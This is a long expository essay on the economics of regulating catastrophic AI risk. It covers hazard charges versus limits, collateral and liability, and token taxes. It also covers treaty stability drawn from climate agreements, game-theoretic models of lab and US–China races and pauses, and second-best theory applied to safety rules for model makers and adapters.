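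In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study risks that depend more on how a technology is used. In their model, society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is, and the optimum is for industries to adopt it gradually. Companies adopt it too fast if they don't bear all the damage. Applying the same rule to all industries helps but generally doesn't reproduce the optimum, because misuse does more damage in some industries than in others. This supports different charges for different uses, but such charges don't solve the problem of a race to build the technology.

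### A charge or a limit

In the example with one company, a charge of 4 and a limit of 8 units have the same effect. They differ when the government doesn't know how much the company gains. Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). With a charge, the government sets the price of risk but doesn't control how much risk the company takes. A limit gives it that control but may forbid something very valuable.

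Suppose another unit earns the company either 15 − x or 9 − x, with equal odds, and the government has to decide before it knows which. The table shows how much value society loses compared with a planner who does know.

| Harm from another unit | Best charge | Loss with the charge | Best limit | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 4 | 0.75 | 8 | 3 |
| 2x | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

Weitzman's rule, in its simplest form, is to prefer a limit to a charge if marginal harm rises faster than the company's marginal gain falls. Under a limit, a mistake about the company's gains can't lead to far too much risk. If marginal harm rises more slowly, a charge is better because it lets the company use its knowledge.

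By this test, a limit is clearly better than a charge in Gan's race. A lab's gain from arriving a month earlier is 2.75 percent at any common pace, while the hazard that the month adds rises 33-fold between the common rule and the race. Small errors in the charge therefore have large effects. Lowering it from 2.67 to 2.50 percent doubles the probability of catastrophe, from 6 to 12 percent. If a lead were worth twice as much as the government thought, a lab at the planner's pace would gain 5.25 percent by arriving a month earlier, and the 2.67 percent charge wouldn't deter it. The common rule doesn't depend on the value of a lead, although labs are more tempted to break it when a lead is worth more.

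A very high charge above a fixed limit combines the two. If labs pay nothing for arriving in month 69 or later and 6 percent for each month before that, they have no reason to speed up even if the government has underestimated the contest by half. This amounts to a limit with a fine attached, so it gives up the main advantage of a charge, which is that a company with an unusually good reason to go faster can pay to do so.

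### Collecting the money in advance

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If each developer in Tan's game has assets of 50, a charge of 200 deters it no more than a charge of 50 would, and the race threshold is only 16.7. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) find that mandatory testing alone doesn't achieve the social optimum, but that testing combined with liability comes close when tests are cheap, even if developers' liability is limited. Testing helps because it catches some of the dangerous systems whose damage their developers couldn't have paid for.

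Even a solvent company could not compensate anyone after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes that a developer hand over collateral before deployment, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. The developer would forfeit the collateral if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system caused harm.

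Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but his trigger makes a smaller sum sufficient. The 200 in his formula is a payment that the developer makes only if the system is unsafe, which has a probability of 10 percent. A developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose its collateral, so collateral of 20 has the same effect. However, someone has to estimate the 10 percent in advance, whereas a court that awards damages afterwards only has to establish what happened.

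Even the expected harm can exceed what any company owns. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which puts the value of about 340 million American lives at $3.4 quadrillion. Counting only those lives, a company would have to post $34 trillion in collateral to cover a 1 percent risk of extinction, and $340 billion to cover a risk of one in 10,000. If the risk is anywhere near the estimates in surveys of AI researchers, a charge based on the full expected harm amounts to a ban.

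Tan thinks that smaller charges would still help, because the same failures of control could cause both survivable disasters and extinction. A company that prevents the survivable disasters would then also reduce the risk of extinction. That seems plausible for disasters caused by a system that pursues the wrong goals, but it is less plausible for hacking or fraud, which a company might prevent with filters that do nothing about loss of control.

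Insurance also collects money in advance, through premiums based on the insurer's estimate of the risk. But Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI and proposes four government measures to build a market, which he hopes will speed up AI adoption. Such a market could make companies more careful about losses that insurers expect to pay, but premiums wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, because there would be no claims afterward.

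### Who levies the charge

A country that counts only its own losses sets the charge too low. In the example with one company, a country that would suffer a fifth of the harm prefers a charge of about 1.1 instead of 4, and the company uses almost 11 units instead of 8. A higher charge may also drive developers abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could move their computing to the jurisdiction with the lowest tax.

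A tax on sales is harder to escape. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that developers often bill for. At a 10 percent rate, the country where a customer uses the AI would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens, wherever the model runs. Companies that supply computing power would check the developers' token counts. Countries without their own AI labs could therefore raise money from AI too, although Irwin and colleagues discuss whether the leading AI powers might block the tax.

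The proposal is meant to address unemployment and lost tax revenue, and it would do little about a race. It exempts sales between businesses and doesn't tax the training of new models. Irwin and colleagues prefer it to a tax on computation partly because it poses less risk to innovation. That is a disadvantage in a charge meant to slow dangerous research. An importing country could instead vary the surcharge with a developer's safety record and waive it for developers that already pay a hazard charge at home. Foreign labs would then have a reason to slow down if the country were a large enough market.

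### Current proposals in the United States

American politicians have recently shown more interest in liability than in a tax on risk. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which raises the question of who should pay. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

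Letting third parties sue matters because Pigou's rule concerns harm to people outside the transaction. A customer can negotiate a contract with an AI company, but the victim of a hacking attack can't. The hacking bill covers a kind of harm after which victims are usually still alive to sue and courts still function. For larger disasters, senators have considered a rule instead of a charge. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

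The tax proposals that Faivre and Cen list mostly aim to raise or redistribute money. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock to start a public wealth fund, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on data centers' electricity use. In Gan's model, taking the same fraction of every lab's value would not slow the race, because the winner would still get the same multiple of what the losers got. Taxing only the winner's extra profits would slow it. Taking two-thirds of the prize would have about the same effect as a charge of 1.25 percent for each month saved.

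Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A tax could be easier to pass than either, though the president could still veto it. Faivre and Cen note that budget reconciliation allows major tax legislation to pass with a simple majority, while other bills often need a supermajority in the Senate.

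## Using the optimum as a treaty target

A tax on AI development applies only in the country that levies it. To slow development everywhere, governments would have to agree on a target, such as a speed limit or a pause, and keep to it without a world government to enforce it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even when no outside authority compels them to. An agreement to meet the planner's optimum is often not self-enforcing, but one with a less ambitious target may be.

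### Two tests for a treaty

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, sets two tests for a treaty. No country should gain by staying out of it, and no party should gain by breaking it. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), economists usually check the first test by asking whether the group of members is stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

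Barrett considers the first test the harder one, because international law requires countries to keep the treaties they have joined but leaves them free not to join. A treaty that deters members from leaving needs no extra punishment for cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is what it would have done outside the treaty. This argument assumes that countries can see what the others are doing, but a country might hide an AI training run, so for AI the second test is a separate problem.

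### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1995) gives a worked example in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Ten identical countries can each cut pollution. Each unit cut brings every country a benefit of 10, and a country's cost rises with the square of the amount it cuts. A country that considers only itself cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members.

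| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by not joining, so it stays out. The planner's optimum is a treaty of all ten countries, but any member could raise its own benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. The stable treaty of three achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

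In this example, three countries sign however much is at stake. Barrett's 1998 model shows why large treaties tend to form when cooperation adds little. Suppose each of 150 countries can pay 4 to give every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all pay, each ends up with 446. A country that leaves saves its 4 and loses only 3, so it gets 447. The other 149 could threaten to stop paying too, but nobody would believe them because each would give up 443. Only two countries sign. Each gets 2, and neither leaves, because the other would then stop paying rather than lose 1 on its own.

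Now suppose paying costs 149 and brings a benefit of only 1 to every country. If all 150 pay, each ends up with 1. If one leaves and the rest keep paying, they only break even, so they lose nothing by abandoning the treaty. Their threat to do so is believable, and a country that left would lose its 1, so all 150 sign. This treaty is worth 150 in total, while the first, which doesn't form, would have been worth 66,900.

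Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, and it phased out the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer. This seems to contradict Barrett's general result, but he replies that rich countries gained so much from a ban that each would have introduced one alone. The treaty had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries that didn't join, and it restricted trade with those countries. Economists have found exceptions to his result, for example when the countries that benefit most from cooperation also have the lowest costs.

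Full cooperation between two countries is always possible in Barrett's model, because neither wants to keep to a treaty if the other leaves it. That is encouraging for AI if the United States and China are the only countries that matter, but less so if a treaty also has to cover every country that could host a large data center.

### Penalties for staying out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a way to keep larger groups together. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the penalty applies to trade rather than emissions, members can punish an outsider without polluting more themselves. In Nordhaus's model, members even profit from the tariff, since a small one shifts the terms of trade in their favour.

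In one example, the club requires a carbon price of $25 a ton. All other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region ever joined the climate club. With a required carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and with a price of $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them.

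When the club required a carbon price of $100, it mostly failed. Some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, the highest Nordhaus tried. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide was lower than when the club required $50, because most regions chose to pay the tariff and too few members remained to make it costly. In each simulation the required price equals the assumed worldwide damage from a ton of emissions, so $100 is the planner's optimum if the damage is $100. A club that insists on that optimum can therefore end up with a lower average carbon price than one that requires half as much.

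These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus wants to amend international trade law to forbid retaliation. Much of the American gain also comes from taxing countries that are still outside the club, so it would shrink as they joined. For AI, a club could deny outsiders advanced chips or access to its markets. This might persuade a country that hosts data centers or buys AI services. It would probably do less to restrain a government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the world, because such a government would accept losing a few percent of its trade for a chance to win.

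### When two firms restrain each other

Two rivals may not need an outside penalty if each can respond to the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can change how fast it develops its capabilities at any moment, between zero and a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum and determines the level of capabilities that is safe. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level. If it goes past, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with the distance, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Restraint means that both firms keep level with safety research, so they still make progress.

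Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety research advances at half the full speed of development, and the hazard is the same at any distance past the threshold. These rates come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking their unit of time to be ten years. Their formulas give the following results for two firms that start at the threshold.

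| Hazard past the threshold | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Racing only |
| 5 to 10 percent a year | Racing or restraint |
| Above 10 percent a year | Restraint only |

If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent under restraint. When the hazard is below 5 percent, both firms find the extra growth worth the danger, so they have no common interest in a treaty, even if a disaster would do terrible harm to everyone else. The upper limit concerns a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival who will race whatever happens. If the leading firm slows to the safe speed, it gives up half of its 20 percent growth but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10 percent.

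A treaty could do the most good between the two limits. Suppose the hazard is 9 percent a year and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent. Restraint is then worth 4.0 years of current profits to each firm, and racing is worth 3.4. Both prefer restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can sustain restraint if each keeps to the safe speed until the other breaks away, then races forever.

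The firms also have to pause early enough, because they lose growth during a pause while models already past the threshold remain dangerous. At a hazard of 9 percent, two equally advanced firms would rather keep racing than pause if safety research needed more than about 15 months to catch up.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's advances only when new models are deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps much of that lead even if the rival then races. In the example above, when the hazard is 9 percent, firms can sustain restraint with a delay of up to about six years between development and deployment. At 6 percent, the limit is about ten months. Transparency therefore matters most where the danger is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile.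 Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One weakness of this version is its assumption that hidden models create no danger until they are deployed, since a company could lose control of a model that it uses only internally.

### Why other rivals are not deterred

These results seem to conflict with Tan's finding, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that no catastrophe is large enough to deter the race. Part of the conflict disappears because Tan makes the disaster more damaging but leaves its probability unchanged, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely. In their model, a disaster also destroys the profits that the firms are racing for. A higher probability of disaster slows the rivals in Tan's model too. If the chance that a system is safe falls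 from 90 to 50 percent, the prize has to be worth 20 instead of 11.1 before they deploy, because they would often lose it.

The rest of the conflict comes from Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, and its rival may also hold back after catching up. Their model also has a racing equilibrium at intermediate hazards, in which firms behave much as they do in Tan's model.

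The RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the rivals choose before the race begins, lies between the two. In that study, restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's game has a similar condition. If each rival holds back as long as the other does, restraint is stable until the prize is worth 22.2. That limit rises to 122 if each rival would lose 1,000 instead of 100, so the size of the loss matters after all.

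Racing is also an equilibrium whenever the prize is worth more than 11.1. For prizes between 11.1 and 22.2, the outcome depends on what the rivals expect of each other, and a treaty could settle those expectations. But the planner would wait until the prize was worth 33.3. A treaty with that target would fail the second test for any prize between 22.2 and 33.3, because each rival would rather break it even if it were certain that the other would comply. Without penalties or a way to share the prize, 22.2 is the highest target that these two rivals can keep.

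### How long two countries can keep a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a treaty could last between two countries when one is six months behind the other. Under the treaty, both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to copy as the gap closes.

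Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its programme and both get 1.0. The agreement deters cheating as long as the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 percent, because the expected payoff from cheating at that chance is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. More intensive monitoring detects cheating sooner but lowers both countries' payoffs. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the amount by which keeping the agreement is better than racing.

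Computing power doubles every six months even while research is paused. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up faster, which leaves the monitors less time to find it.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
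| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, or a different period under other assumptions, the payoff falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Neither country is then willing to keep paying for enough monitoring, even though the follower's lag hasn't changed since the pause began.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
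|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

In Gan's simulation, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if countries race, 27 percent with a mutual pause of 12 months, 7 percent with one of 24 months, and 2.3 percent with one of 36 months. A planner who looked only at this risk would choose at least 36 months, which is almost twice as long as the countries can keep the agreement in the basic example. The low figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development. If each country instead has to get through the dangerous period itself,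 the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also models each review of the agreement separately, which leaves out the possibility that countries expecting it to collapse in month 19 would start cheating sooner. And Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though in the paper's calibration a leader that is overtaken restarts on schedule and still completes its development first.

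Governments might also want more assurance than the model gives them. A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times out of three. By Gan's formula, raising the chance of discovery to 90 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

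A more dangerous race doesn't always make the agreement easier to keep. The basic example assumes that a race between the two countries brings a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the simulation's 80 percent instead, a leader that discovers cheating at the beginning of the pause would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart the race doesn't deter it from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Barrett found the same problem in large treaties, where a threat to abandon the agreement deters nobody if those who make it would be worse off for carrying it out.

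### What current proposals would fix

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is one of the most specific published proposals. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The plan therefore fixes the capability level at which development pauses and the length of the pause. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and developers train models only in audited facilities. The five-year pause is far longer than any pause that holds in the table above, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or larger gains from cooperation than Gan assumes.

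The same group also analyzed a policy that comes closer to setting a level of risk. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would cap it. The group judged that this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation instead of a treaty. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Such an American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Gan finds that some domestic limits can raise global risk if a foreign rival keeps racing.

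Talks between the American and Chinese governments have so far concerned procedures and principles. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that, after a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for handling incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

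| | Risk | Speed or capability | Waiting period | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No limit in the treaty terms that Gan describes | Stop at the level of top human experts | 2035 to 2040 | Declared computing power, inspections, audited training |
| Amodei's outline | The government may block risky training | No general pause | Perhaps 60 to 90 days between much stronger models | Assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside labs |
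| US-China talks | No limit announced | No limit announced | None announced | Regular talks and a channel for incidents |

Countries might also sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. Fudenberg and Koh cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, as one of the works that outline this approach. As with Nordhaus's tariff, a country could impose this penalty without abandoning its own restraint, but the danger of war would be much greater.

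### Why the optimum is seldom the negotiated term

A planner's optimum for AI usually depends on a hazard that inspectors can't observe. They can count chips, visit data centers and check how many days have passed since a developer finished a model. Two governments might also agree on an inspection while disagreeing about the danger. In Jones's simplest model, a government that puts the hazard at 1 percent a year would run AI for 40 years, and one that puts it at 2 percent would shut it down immediately, so no treaty could set a pace that both considered optimal.

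Simple terms that apply equally to everyone are also easier to negotiate. In Nordhaus's example, three countries divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. If they start with 100 each, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but a new majority can always overturn that division too. He prefers a common carbon price to separate limits for each country partly because countries then have only one number to argue about. The same is true of a common waiting period for AI, but the bargain would still be unequal, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage. In Gan's example, if the leader could expect to win 55 percent of the contested control in a race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperation and the agreement could hold only until month 10.8.

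The terms that are easiest to negotiate may be far from the optimum. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the common rule lengthens the most dangerous period of AI development from 18 to 69 months. Amodei's waiting period would have to apply 17 to 26 times to add those 51 months. Plan A's pause would add 60 months in one step, but it depends on inspections more than the other proposals do.

Negotiators can use a planner's calculation, without writing the result into the treaty, to estimate how much each country would gain from cooperation. That gain limits what each should be willing to pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement holds for about two months longer for each percentage point by which the parties lower the risk under it. A safety requirement that inspectors can check during their existing visits may therefore be worth more to the parties than a stricter speed limit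 that one of them would soon want to break.

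## Checking whether a partial step makes things worse

Without a treaty, a government can still regulate the developers within its reach. Regulating them may move them toward the planner's optimum yet leave safety or total welfare lower than before. A theorem from welfare economics explains why this can happen, and recent models of AI development show where to expect it.

### The theorem of the second best

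In *The General Theory of Second Best* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that once one condition of the optimum can't be met, the others are usually no longer the right ones to meet. The problem in the two-developer race is an example of this general result.

Suppose that developers A and B choose speeds x and y. Faster development brings benefits, but costs rise with speed and so does a shared danger. If the danger depends on their total speed, let total welfare be

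12(x + y) − x²/2 − y²/2 − (x + y)²/2.

If it depends on how far one developer gets ahead of the other, let total welfare be

4(x + y) − x²/2 − y²/2 − (x − y)²/2.

In both cases a planner would set each developer's speed at 4. Now suppose A goes at 8 and nobody can slow it down, but a government can choose B's speed.

| B's speed | Welfare if total speed is dangerous | Welfare if a gap is dangerous |
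|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 (planner's optimum) | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | −12 |

Suppose B has been going at 6 and slows to the planner's 4. When total speed is dangerous, this raises welfare from 20 to 32. B should go even more slowly than the planner wanted, because A's haste makes any further speed more harmful. When a gap is dangerous, slowing B to 4 lowers welfare from 4 to 0 because it extends A's lead, so B should go faster than the planner wanted.

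The derivation is short. Let W_y be the extra welfare from slightly more y. The planner chooses y so that W_y is zero when x is 4. If x is 8 instead, W_y is still zero at the planner's y only if x has no effect on it. Otherwise the best y changes by about

(W_xy ÷ −W_yy) × (change in x),

where W_xy is the effect of slightly more x on W_y, and −W_yy is the rate at which W_y falls as y rises. The fraction is −1/2 if total speed is dangerous and +1/2 if a gap is. A's extra speed of 4 therefore moves B's best speed by 2, down in one case and up in the other.

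Lipsey and Lancaster's proof covers any number of choices that draw on shared resources. At the planner's optimum, F_i = λΦ_i for every choice i. Here F_i is the welfare from a little more of that choice, Φ_i is the amount of resources it uses up, and λ is the value of those resources. A distortion that nobody can remove acts as an extra constraint, and the condition becomes

F_i = λΦ_i + μG_i,

where G_i is the effect of choice i on that constraint and μ is the welfare gained by loosening the constraint slightly. Coincidences aside, the planner's original condition survives only if the distortion costs nothing or choice i has no effect on it.

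Lipsey came to the problem through customs unions, whose members drop tariffs on one another's goods but keep them on everyone else's. Suppose a country has a 50 percent tariff on a machine that costs $100 from the cheapest foreign supplier and $120 from a neighbour. With the tariff, the machines cost buyers $150 and $180, so they buy from the cheapest supplier. If the country drops the tariff only for its neighbour, they switch to the $120 machine. Buyers save $30, but the government loses $50 in revenue, so the country is $20 worse off on each machine even though it has moved closer to free trade. A rule that moves AI development from a careful developer to a less careful one could backfire in the same way.

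### Taxing a polluting monopolist

The standard case of a corrective tax that backfires is Buchanan's polluting monopolist, from 1969. Suppose buyers will pay 24 − q for one more unit when a company sells q units. Each unit costs 4 to make and causes 6 of pollution damage. A planner would choose 14 units, where 24 − q equals the full cost of 10. The monopolist sells only 10 units, because selling more would lower the price of everything it sells.

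| | Units without a tax | Welfare without a tax | Units with a tax of 6 | Welfare with a tax of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing companies | 20 | 80 | 14 | 98 |
| Monopolist | 10 | 90 | 7 | 73.5 |

A tax equal to the harm brings competing companies to the planner's optimum, but it makes the monopolist, which already sells too little, sell even less. The best policy for this monopolist would be a subsidy of 8 per unit, even though it pollutes. If each unit caused 14 of harm, the monopolist would be selling too much, and the best tax would be 8 per unit. Taxing the monopolist for the full harm lowers welfare whenever the harm is below about 13.3 per unit.

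A government that knew only about the pollution would set the tax at the wrong level, and might tax what it should subsidize. An AI developer can race to build a model and also use its market power to overcharge customers for it. A tax on sales would then raise the price further, while a tax on the pace of research might not.

### When the planner's rule still holds

If every choice affected every other, the theorem would give governments little guidance except to solve everything at once. In 1965 Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston replied that piecemeal policy, which corrects one problem at a time, still works when the distorted choice is separable from the rest, meaning that the distortion doesn't change what society gains or loses from a little more of anything else. The extra term in Lipsey and Lancaster's condition is then zero.

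Near-separability is often good enough. If A's speed affected the case for B's speed only a tenth as much as in the total-speed example, B's best speed would be 3.8, close to the planner's 4. A country can prosecute people who use AI for fraud without first agreeing on a global speed limit, because the benefit of stopping a fraud depends little on how fast foreign labs move. The benefit of limiting the speed of its own labs depends much more on that.

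Sometimes a government knows that two choices interact but not in which direction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that the first-best rule is then the best guess. In the example with A and B, if the danger is equally likely to come from total speed or from a gap, average welfare is 12 when B goes at 6 or at 2, and 16 when it goes at the planner's 4. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* replies that following this advice can do a lot of damage. It finds no general presumption in favour of any policy, including leaving things as they are, once Ng's key assumption is replaced with one closer to the facts. In AI policy, the two directions are seldom equally likely anyway, because a government often knows who would get ahead if it slowed its own companies.

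*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* goes further and dismisses the whole theory as fit for blackboard demonstrations but unable to advance the analysis of public issues. This criticism is fair when applied to the theorem alone, which doesn't show whether a particular step will backfire or by how much, but it is less convincing when applied to a model that specifies who responds to a policy and how.

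The theorem may also matter to people who don't set taxes. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from the economics and extends the theorem to the choice of moral and political principles. So someone who uses the planner's optimum only as an ideal can't assume that a world with more of the optimum's features is better.

### A safety rule for one of two companies

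Many companies build AI products by adapting another company's model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two companies a regulator should target. One argument for targeting the adapter is that a medical screening tool raises different concerns from a grammar checker built on the same model.

In their model, the maker brings a product to safety level m, and the adapter then raises it to a final level s. In the simplest case, each company's cost is the square of what it contributes, and the finished product earns revenue equal to s. If the companies split the revenue evenly, their surpluses are

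maker: s/2 − m²,

adapter: s/2 − (s − m)².

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore contributes 0.25, giving safety of 0.50 and a joint surplus of 0.375. A planner maximising the joint surplus would count all of the revenue and have each company contribute 0.50, giving safety of 1.00 and a joint surplus of 0.50.

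Suppose the companies already reach a safety level of 0.50, and a regulator requires the adapter to reach at least 0.49. The rule lowers safety to 0.49, because the maker now knows that the adapter must make up for whatever safety the maker leaves out, and so contributes nothing. The adapter then spends 0.49², or 0.240, to earn 0.245, and goes ahead because this leaves a tiny surplus. The maker gets 0.245 for doing nothing, compared with 0.1875 before the rule.

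If the floor f is above 0.50, an adapter that had to do all the work would lose money and withdraw, so the maker contributes f − √(f/2), just enough for the adapter to break even. The table shows the results of Laufer and colleagues' formulas for several rules if the companies keep the even split.

| Rule | Maker contributes | Adapter contributes | Safety | Maker's surplus | Adapter's surplus | Joint surplus |
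|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| Adapter at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Adapter at least 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Adapter at least 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Maker at least 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Maker at least 0.30, adapter at least 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
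| Maker at least 0.50, adapter at least 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the adapter lowers safety by as much as a quarter. Floors from 0.50 to about 0.81 raise safety but reduce the joint surplus, because the adapter does most of the safety work and each additional unit costs more than the last. Such a floor can still be worthwhile if people outside the companies benefit from safety. With a floor of 0.60, the public would have to gain at least 0.78 per unit of safety, while the companies earn 1.

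The best floor for the maker alone is 0.50, the same as the planner's. The adapter adds 0.25 whatever the maker does, so this is a separable case of the kind Davis and Whinston described. But the maker reacts to a floor on the adapter, so the best floor for the adapter alone is 1.125, stricter than the planner's 1.00. That floor gives a joint surplus of 0.42, slightly less than the best floor on the maker gives.

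If the regulator binds only the maker, the maker's surplus falls from 0.19 to 0.125, so it would still have reason to object. When the regulator binds both companies, both can gain. Each wanted the other to contribute more from the beginning, but the adapter moves last and has no reason to keep a promise to contribute more. Regulation makes that promise credible, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

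The loss of surplus depends heavily on the fixed split. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the split that maximises their joint surplus under the 0.49 floor, the maker's share of the revenue rises to about 88 percent and the maker contributes half of the safety. The joint surplus is 0.37, almost as high as without regulation, but safety is still 0.49.
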